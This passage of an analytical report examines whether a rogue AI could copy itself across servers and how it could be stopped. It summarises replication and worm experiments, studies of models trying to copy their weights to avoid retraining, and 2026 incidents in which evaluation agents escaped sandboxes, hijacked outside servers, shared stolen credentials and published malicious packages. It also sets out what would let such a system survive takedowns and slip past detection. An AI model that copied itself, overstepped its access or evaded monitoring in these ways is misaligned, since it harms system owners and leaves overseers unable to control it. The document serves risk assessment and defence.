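| Found the web application | 48 | 36 | 35 |
| Obtained login details | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Logged in to the target | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Gained full control of it | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Found the model's files | 27 | 35 | 35 |
| Copied the weights to the target | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| Started the model there | 16 | 4 | 34 |
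| Got a reply from the new copy | 16 | 2 | 29 |

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on one data-centre processor, copied itself in 33 per cent of these runs, or 27 per cent if refusals count as failures. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, or 72 per cent counting refusals, but it installed a larger Qwen model instead of itself because it ran on its developer's systems and had no access to its own weights. An escaped AI in the same position could pass its instructions to a successor, but the successor would not have its abilities.

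Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took control of the target every time but produced only two working copies. It struggled to move and start a very large model, which is ordinary system administration. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 had largely overcome this problem. Developers are unlikely to hold back such progress, because customers want agents that can install software.

Refusals gave inconsistent protection. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs in the first round of tests, none of 114 in the second, and 327 of 421 in the third. Whether it refused depended partly on how the researchers described the task. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

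The researchers then tested whether the model could spread from one server to the next. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada with a single prompt, which contained no attack code and no information about later targets. The model broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and started the new copy. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. Each target had a different kind of flaw. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each, and the last one was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

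This chain shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. If each step succeeded independently a third of the time, only about one chain in 27 would get through three steps. But a population of agents can keep spreading after a failure, because every working copy can try again.

All four machines were servers with powerful processors and fast connections. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes. Sending it would take 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, but 13 hours from a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. In some runs the agent downloaded the same model from a public website instead of sending the file, which nobody had suggested.

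### A worm that shares its processors

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a different design, in which only infected machines with a suitable graphics processor run a model. The other infected machines send questions to these and follow the instructions they get back, so a camera or an old office computer can take part without holding any of the model in its own memory. If one of the machines running a model fails, the others running one take over its work.

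The researchers built a closed network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one known weakness, and five counted as having graphics processors. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

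On average, the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (61.8 per cent). A typical run produced about five generations of copies, and the maximum was seven. The paper reports that the worm took control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure seems to be the share it controlled of the machines whose weakness it had identified.

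Only 44 per cent of individual attempts to take control succeeded. In most failures, the worm's approach was sensible but its code contained mistakes. The worm still spread much further than that figure suggests because different copies kept returning to the same machines.

Conficker could exploit only the weaknesses programmed into it, so a patch for the Windows flaw permanently closed one of its main routes. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out a method of attack for each machine it encountered. It could also read published advisories to exploit flaws that became public after its model's training ended. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines with such flaws. Patching would still reduce the number of machines open to a worm like this, but no single patch would stop it.

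However, the seven-day runs didn't fully test whether the worm could survive on stolen hardware. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors and wanted to run several networks at once, so they used a shared pool of processors to handle all the worm's queries to its model. The worm therefore kept its model even when it lost an infected machine, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have spread faster than it would have on its own.

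A separate test covered the missing step on machines with real graphics processors. The worm installed the model, started it and launched a new copy of itself in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. This shows that the worm can obtain processors of its own, but the test did not show whether it could keep enough of them for a week while owners were removing it.

Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure because any surviving copies can continue. This is true only while some of those copies are on machines with graphics processors. A worm that had infected thousands of cameras but only three servers with graphics processors would depend on those servers much as an ordinary botnet depends on its command servers.

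### How much the experiments say about real networks

In both studies, the researchers chose vulnerable targets and left out active defences. Air and colleagues gave each web application one simple flaw and stored the server's login details where a real application rarely would. They also told the agent which machine to attack. Guan and colleagues' worm had to explore its network, but every machine there had a weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall.

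Gregory Kurtzer's objection to Anthropic's television-box study, that its researchers had engineered it to succeed, therefore partly applies here too. Both teams have reasonable answers, but neither answer shows how far such a system would get among well-defended machines. Air and colleagues say their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that AI's ability to break in is improving separately. Guan and colleagues say they wanted to measure how well the worm reasoned about realistic weaknesses. They also deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide.

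Earlier researchers had raised a more basic doubt, that models small enough to run on one processor were too weak to do this. Such models lose track of long tasks, repeat failed attempts and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues reply that knowledge is the main thing these models lack, and that a good harness can supply it. Their harness divided the work into stages, kept notes, provided relevant technical guidance and handled most of the copying with ready-made tools. With this help, the worm launched a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over.

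That is a strong reply about what a skilled human attacker could build, but a weaker one about a rogue AI, which would have to write or steal such a harness. The AI would need to do this only once, because every copy could carry the harness.

The supply of targets probably limits spread more than the success rate does. In the earlier model of worms, an infection dies out unless each copy produces, on average, more than one other before someone removes it. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and a third of attempts succeed, as with Qwen3.6-27B. With unlimited easy targets, a copy would produce about eight others a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. To keep the infection going, a copy that lasted ten days would need to find just over one suitable server in that time, while a copy removed after a day would need to find that many in a day.

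A suitable server has to be reachable from the internet, vulnerable to attack and equipped with enough graphics memory. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is "likely the primary bottleneck" outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. Guan and colleagues' design eases the problem because most infected machines don't need a graphics processor. Some still do, and in a real company fewer than five in 33 machines might have one.

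### Whether models try to spread unprompted

Some models have tried to copy themselves without a direct order, but mostly in situations researchers had designed to encourage this. Air and colleagues summarise several such studies. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that advanced models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a group of computers and pressured them to keep a service running, and more than half of the models tried to replicate.

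The highest rates of attempted self-copying come from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy out its weights, the model tried to do so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even though models had become far more capable. The evidence therefore suggests that particular circumstances can lead models to try to copy themselves, but that they have no constant drive to do so.

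AI agents sometimes write malware that copies itself but not the model that wrote it. For example, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three Claude agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, in some cases with self-replicating malware that nobody had asked for. The newer Claude Mythos 5 ended 98 per cent of its runs in a truce, although it often locked the other agents out first.

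In a milder case, Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past a security control, though they had not told it to improve itself. They had expected it might interfere with anything it could reach, so they kept the network's outer barriers on systems it could not control.

In both experiments, the agents went beyond their instructions to finish a task. An agent might copy itself for the same reason, even if it placed no value on its own survival, because it is more likely to finish a long assignment if it keeps running and has plenty of computing power.

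### Intrusions into real systems in 2026

The most extensive known intrusion began at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. Starting on 8 July, agents escaped the environment and searched for material that would help them pass the test. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, they had run their own commands on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and had gained full control of at least one machine.

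One agent also set up a program on the hijacked servers to keep directing them. It checked a public dataset for new orders every five seconds and posted the results there. For about two days, the agents were in effect running a small botnet whose command channel, much like PoeLLM's poem, was on a public website.

The agents worked together through a software store on OpenAI's network, where they left notes and shared stolen passwords and tools. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the store. This did not require any model to copy itself.

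The models were still running on OpenAI's machines. The company stopped the tests on 20 July and shut down the research model mainly responsible on 25 July. The 41 servers had given the agents access to data and other systems, but OpenAI could still switch the agents off.

A monitoring tool had flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty didn't use that control because they decided they didn't need to stop the test. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

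OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three intrusions in 141,006 test runs. The company found a fourth in August. In each case the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an error had left the model connected.

The models reacted differently to real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

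Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It also looked for a phone number to open the accounts it needed, and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. An AI trying to survive on its own would also need accounts and money, but this model looked for them only to solve a puzzle.

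In its September assessment of the four cases, Anthropic identified two faults: recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output piece by piece, and those copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. But during the intrusion, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

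Reminding the model to stay within its assigned systems helped only briefly. When researchers replayed the intrusion, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent if it had taken three more steps since then. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

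An AI agent can also take unauthorised actions when its testers have given it internet access deliberately, rather than left a connection open by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had done so in the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Scientific American reported that some agents in the institute's tests exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended, and concluded that agents need no agenda of their own to cause damage.

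### Whether any model has copied itself

No model seems to have copied its weights to an outside machine during these intrusions. Anthropic's July report said that Claude had not done so in the first three cases. Its September assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four cases. OpenAI's account of its agents' actions in July includes stolen credentials, data and code, but no copied weights.

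Later reports don't seem to have changed this. In mid-October, Nolan still said that models spreading between household devices on their own might be months away. By early December, there was no public report of a model copying itself onto a stranger's computer outside an experiment.

That is reasonable evidence that today's models rarely try, since companies have searched a very large number of records. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious as the four known cases. The evidence is much weaker for open-weight models that other people run, because nobody collects their transcripts. Victims may not notice an intrusion either. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two it had reached by then had not detected theirs. The fourth case dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

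## Which takedown methods would work against a rogue AI

Police and companies have damaged botnets by arresting people, seizing money, servers and domain names, removing malware remotely, patching flaws, and persuading manufacturers and network operators to act. Each method needs a target, such as a person to arrest or a server to seize, which a rogue AI may not have. No AI is publicly known to have kept itself running on stolen hardware, so any assessment of these methods has to rely on the botnet cases and the experiments of 2026. Which methods would work also depends on how the AI uses its machines.

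### An AI on a few servers directing ordinary bots

An AI could run its weights on a few powerful servers and send orders to thousands of ordinary bots. This would look to defenders much like the Emotet or Qakbot botnets, with a model in place of the human operator.

Seizing a rogue AI's servers would do more damage than seizing servers did to either of those gangs. When police took Emotet's servers, most of the people behind it were elsewhere and could start again. An AI that lost every server running its weights could do nothing, so the seizure would also have the effect of an arrest. The servers might well hold the private key for signing commands, since the AI would need access to it. Defenders who captured the key could order the bots to delete their malware.

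To stop a rogue AI, a seizure would have to reach every server at nearly the same time. Microsoft disabled 94 per cent of TrickBot's known servers in 2020, and the botnet still recovered. Defenders would also have to look for stored copies of the AI's weights, which do nothing by themselves but which someone could use to restart it.

Seizing a rogue AI's money would help only if the AI was paying a hosting company, which would cut it off when the payments stopped. An AI that hijacks servers uses them without paying.

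The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face came close to this arrangement. OpenAI could stop it by switching off the models, without having to clean the hijacked servers first.

### Full copies on hijacked machines with graphics processors

If every hijacked machine holds a complete copy of the AI, there is no command server to seize. Air and colleagues point out that defenders would have to disable every copy. If they find each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they find all *N* copies is

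*p*^*N*

If defenders had a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, they would find all of 40 copies about two times in three, but all of 1,000 copies only about once in 23,000 tries. Real copies would not be independent, because a method that finds one may find all those set up in the same way. Still, an early response has a much better chance of finding every copy because there are fewer to find.

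Any copies that survive can multiply. If their number doubles every *D* days, the population returns to its old size after

*D* × log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) days

If defenders remove 990 of a rogue AI's 1,000 copies and the rest double every two days, the AI is back to 1,000 copies in about 13 days. Removing 999 leaves a tenth as many copies but delays the recovery by only another week, to about 20 days. As with Conficker, defenders would need to keep finding copies or close the routes by which new ones spread.

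Removing a rogue AI remotely would be harder than removing Emotet or Qakbot. Police reached the machines infected with that malware through the gangs' own update and command systems, but a copy of the AI that takes no outside orders has no such system to capture. The AI could also be an open-weight model, and many owners of AI servers have lawfully downloaded such models themselves. Finding its weights on a server therefore wouldn't prove that anyone broke in, and a tool that deleted them everywhere would destroy innocent people's property.

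The owners of the machines and the companies that host them are the best-placed defenders. They don't need a warrant to disconnect a server, wipe it and reinstall its software. A cloud company can also search for the same signs of intrusion across many customers.

Defenders could fight a worm like the one built by Guan and colleagues by first cleaning the few infected machines that run the model. The other infected machines would then receive no instructions, although the malware on them would still need removing.

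### One model split across many household devices

A model spread over television boxes in different homes would be almost immune to a raid but very sensitive to small losses. If each group of *n* devices runs one copy of the model and defenders remove a share *q* of all devices at random, the share of groups still complete is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

Removing one box in ten would stop about four out of five groups of 15 boxes. If each group needed 167 boxes, as a trillion-parameter model might, removing one box in a hundred would stop about the same share of groups, whereas a proxy seller would lose only 1 per cent of the business.

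Losing devices would do lasting damage only if the losses continued, because the AI could replace missing devices or keep spares. The devices have to send one another data for every token, so internet providers that recognised this traffic could block it without entering anyone's home. The devices also have to find one another, and defenders could corrupt their peer lists, as they did with GameOver Zeus.

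Manufacturers could in principle clean millions of boxes with one update, but many makers of cheap boxes never issue updates, and XCPE's manufacturer installed the malware itself. It may be more realistic to rely on other companies, such as the proxy providers that closed Kimwolf's main route into home networks.

| Method | What it acts on | AI on a few servers, with ordinary bots | Full copies on machines with graphics processors | One model split across homes |
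|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | People | Only human helpers | Only human helpers | Only human helpers |
| Seizing money | Accounts and wallets | Useful if the AI rents its servers | Little use on stolen machines | Little use |
| Seizing servers and domains | Central equipment and names | Very strong if it reaches every server | Removes one copy at a time | Useful only if the devices rely on a central server |
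| Remote removal | Software on hijacked machines | Strong if defenders can issue valid commands | Needs a way into each machine | Needs a way in, but small losses do great damage |
| Patching | Routes for new infections | Slows the recruitment of bots | Slows spread, but no single patch is enough | Rarely available for cheap devices |
| Manufacturers and software makers | Updates and default settings | Can shrink the botnet | Can close common openings in AI software | Strong where the maker cooperates |
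| Network and hosting companies | Connections and rented machines | Can cut off the servers | Strong, since they can isolate or wipe machines | Strong, since they can block traffic between homes |

### Why an AI might be harder to remove than a botnet

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, the Berkeley group that ran the experiment in which a model copied itself across four countries. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that he told The Guardian people would soon be unable to stop a rogue AI, because it could copy itself onto thousands of machines. Air and colleagues, including Ladish, write that an agent spreading beyond its original infrastructure has "no single off switch".

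If a rogue AI ran a botnet, police would have nobody to arrest. This is a smaller loss than it seems, because police often could not arrest human operators either. Authorities took down GameOver Zeus, for example, without arresting its operator, Bogachev. Arrests did matter in some cases, such as that of YunHe Wang, who was allegedly rebuilding his proxy business. But unlike a human operator, an AI could not rebuild after losing its last machine, because it would no longer be running.

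A more serious problem is that a rogue AI could rebuild its botnet quickly and cheaply after a takedown. Emotet's gang needed almost a year to regain a sizeable botnet, and Raptor Train's operators mostly worked office hours. An AI could work day and night and run many copies at once. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm running on stolen computing power pays nothing for each new infection, while defenders pay for every response.

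Palisade's public simulator estimates how far an AI agent could spread with an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator used the speeds and success rates from the experiment and projected 13,000 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus in twelve hours. Palisade called this an upper limit, since strong defences would stop most real attempts immediately.

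Emotet's decline after Microsoft blocked macros suggests that a botnet needs more than labour to grow. An AI might have less trouble than Emotet's gang finding new ways to infect machines, but it would still grow more slowly if fewer machines were vulnerable, however hard its copies worked.

The lack of a central command would not by itself make an AI impossible to remove. GameOver Zeus had no central server, but defenders could still redirect its bots. Fully independent copies would avoid this weakness because they would not need to communicate with each other. Ladish's warning is therefore most convincing for full copies on many servers and much less convincing for an AI that relies on a few servers.

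National borders would also make a takedown harder. Palisade described its four-country chain as a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to stop such an agent, according to The Decoder. Police have dealt with botnets in far more countries, but usually after months of preparation, while the model in the experiment crossed three borders in less than three hours.

### Why it might be easier

An AI also has to copy and run files much larger than ordinary malware. In Palisade's experiment, copying the larger Qwen model meant sending about 119 gigabytes, a transfer that a company monitoring its network could notice. Air and colleagues list other signs defenders could look for, including unusual use of graphics processors, new model-serving software and network scanning.

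They also explain why these signs may not be enough. The agents transferred files and set up their copies differently from run to run, so no single pattern would identify them all. Companies that work with AI routinely move large models and start new model servers. Each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, less time than people usually take to respond to an intrusion.

Defenders would have more time against a worm like the one Guan and colleagues tested. It needed hundreds of queries to the model for each target, so it took about five days to reach half of a small network, even though every machine could contact every other. Companies can slow a worm further by dividing their networks into small sections and making users and programs prove their identity for each request. The worm also reused stolen passwords on many machines, which security software can look for. However, it made no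 attempt to hide, and the researchers expect faster models to shorten the delay.

Some agents don't have to move their weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that consist mainly of text files holding their instructions, history and plans. The files would be less than about a millionth the size of a model's weights and would upload in about a second. This weakens the argument from size, but the agent again depends on whoever runs the model. If an AI company runs it, the company can cut the agent off, as it can with a thief who uses a stolen API key.

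Cryptojacking provides the best evidence on whether owners notice heavy computation, and that evidence is mixed, since some campaigns lasted for years despite obvious signs. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 forum post by Derelict, describes the large amount of computing and network traffic that agentic worms need as reassuring, but doubts that defenders can rely on it. That doubt seems reasonable for neglected machines.

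The owners of expensive servers have more reason to look for intruders. A company that rents out graphics processors loses income whenever someone else occupies them, and it can shut a machine down and reinstall its software. But even expensive theft can continue for weeks, as happened with METR's stolen key.

Copies of a rogue AI have to communicate to share work, which leaves evidence like the notes that OpenAI's agents wrote for one another. The AI can avoid this exposure by keeping its copies separate, but then they cannot pool what they learn and may waste effort on the same targets.

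A rogue AI might also have no government protecting it. Russia had reasons to shelter Evil Corp, which spied for it, but a system that answers to nobody would be a danger to every state. This should make it easier for states to cooperate, although that isn't certain. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, another forum post, suggests that such a system might negotiate with, bribe or blackmail governments.

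### The 2024 debate on detection and paid computing

Researchers argued about much of this before anyone had demonstrated an AI breaking into a server and copying itself there. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (31 May 2024), Segerie called for a treaty to stop the spread of AI systems that could copy themselves and adapt, and warned that a point of no return was approaching.

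The former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo was less worried in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*. He replied to the argument that such agents would have vast amounts of skilled labour by saying that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He also thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop it from buying computing power with the proceeds.

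Hjalmar Wijk doubted that rogue AIs could be stopped so easily at the point of payment. He pointed to the many graphics processors that nobody tracks and the weak identity checks at companies that sell or rent them. He agreed that governments could limit the scale of rogue AI, and that it would probably not match companies with far more processors. But he thought removing all of it could be very difficult, as it has been with insurgent groups and hacker networks.

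Ryan Greenblatt was unsure whether an AI would do better to buy computing power or steal it. He thought a ban on purchases would be hard to enforce because it would have to cover ordinary sales and rentals of machines with eight H100 processors. He roughly estimated that a leading model might need 8 to 12 such machines.

Greenblatt's estimate also gives some support to Ngo. A seller can check an order for a hundred advanced processors more easily than an order for one. The smaller models that copied themselves in 2026 needed only a single processor, which Air and colleagues say costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Checks on large orders could therefore restrict the most capable systems but would do little about small ones.

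MaxiDed's merchants easily rented servers for criminals, which also suggests that payment is harder to control than Ngo expected. But those were ordinary servers, and AI processors are more expensive and come from fewer suppliers.

The 2026 evidence on detection supports Ngo less than his argument suggests. OpenAI's staff let their test continue despite a warning from the monitoring tool, and two organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the intrusions. More activity does produce more evidence, but people still have to examine it and act on it.

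Ngo's argument works better as a limit on how many processors a rogue AI could hijack. An AI with ten hijacked processors might escape attention for a long time, but one with ten thousand would be taking them from many paying customers. METR partly agreed in its November 2024 work on rogue replication. It concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate hidden clusters run by agents with expert security skills. Its researchers disagreed, however, about whether minimally capable agents would ever reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which is 250 times the estimated computing power of the Kimwolf botnet.

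### Plans for a loss of control

*Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to advise the president on a response. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack, since that would affect how other countries responded.

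*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines more extreme measures against a system that has already spread around the world and threatens catastrophe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

An internet shutdown would break up a model split between computers in different homes and cut an AI's servers off from their bots. But full copies of a model would stay on their machines and could start spreading again once the connection returned. The shutdown would also prevent defenders from sending out patches and removal tools.

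Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. These agents could work as fast as the rogue AI's copies. But they would have to enter computers without the owners' consent, and models in 2026 damaged real systems after misjudging what their instructions allowed. Defensive agents would be much safer on networks whose owners had agreed to them. Guan and colleagues recommend this kind of use, with AI finding an organisation's own weaknesses and checking patches before an attacker arrives.

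Monitoring exposed AI servers would be a cheaper precaution. SentinelOne and Censys have already surveyed open Ollama machines, which shows that outsiders can find them. Organisations such as Shadowserver, which send botnet warnings to internet providers, could also send them lists of exposed AI servers. Conficker suggests that warnings alone would leave many servers open. Safer default settings and automatic updates would probably do more, since neither depends on owners responding to warnings.

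### Who would have authority to act

An AI company can switch off models on its own machines, and the owner of a hijacked server can wipe it. Hosting companies and internet providers can usually disconnect a customer who endangers others, but none of these parties can act on every copy of a rogue AI.

The FBI could ask for the kind of warrant it used against Qakbot if someone had released the AI as a weapon. It is less clear how a court would treat an AI that had escaped by accident, because lawmakers wrote the US hacking law for crimes by people. To act on machines abroad, a government would need help from foreign authorities or would have to be willing to proceed without it.

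*Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI* could not identify an agency with clear responsibility. Its best guess for the United States was a cybercrime unit in the Defense Department. It considered the UK AI Security Institute more alert to the danger but poorly equipped to pursue an AI across borders. It argued that whichever agency took the job should practise shutting down simulated rogue systems, with human experts playing the AI if necessary.

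Such drills could also settle the legal steps in advance. The FBI began its Qakbot operation four days after a judge approved the warrant. That was quick for a botnet that had existed for about fifteen years, but an AI whose copies doubled every two days would have four times as many after the same wait.
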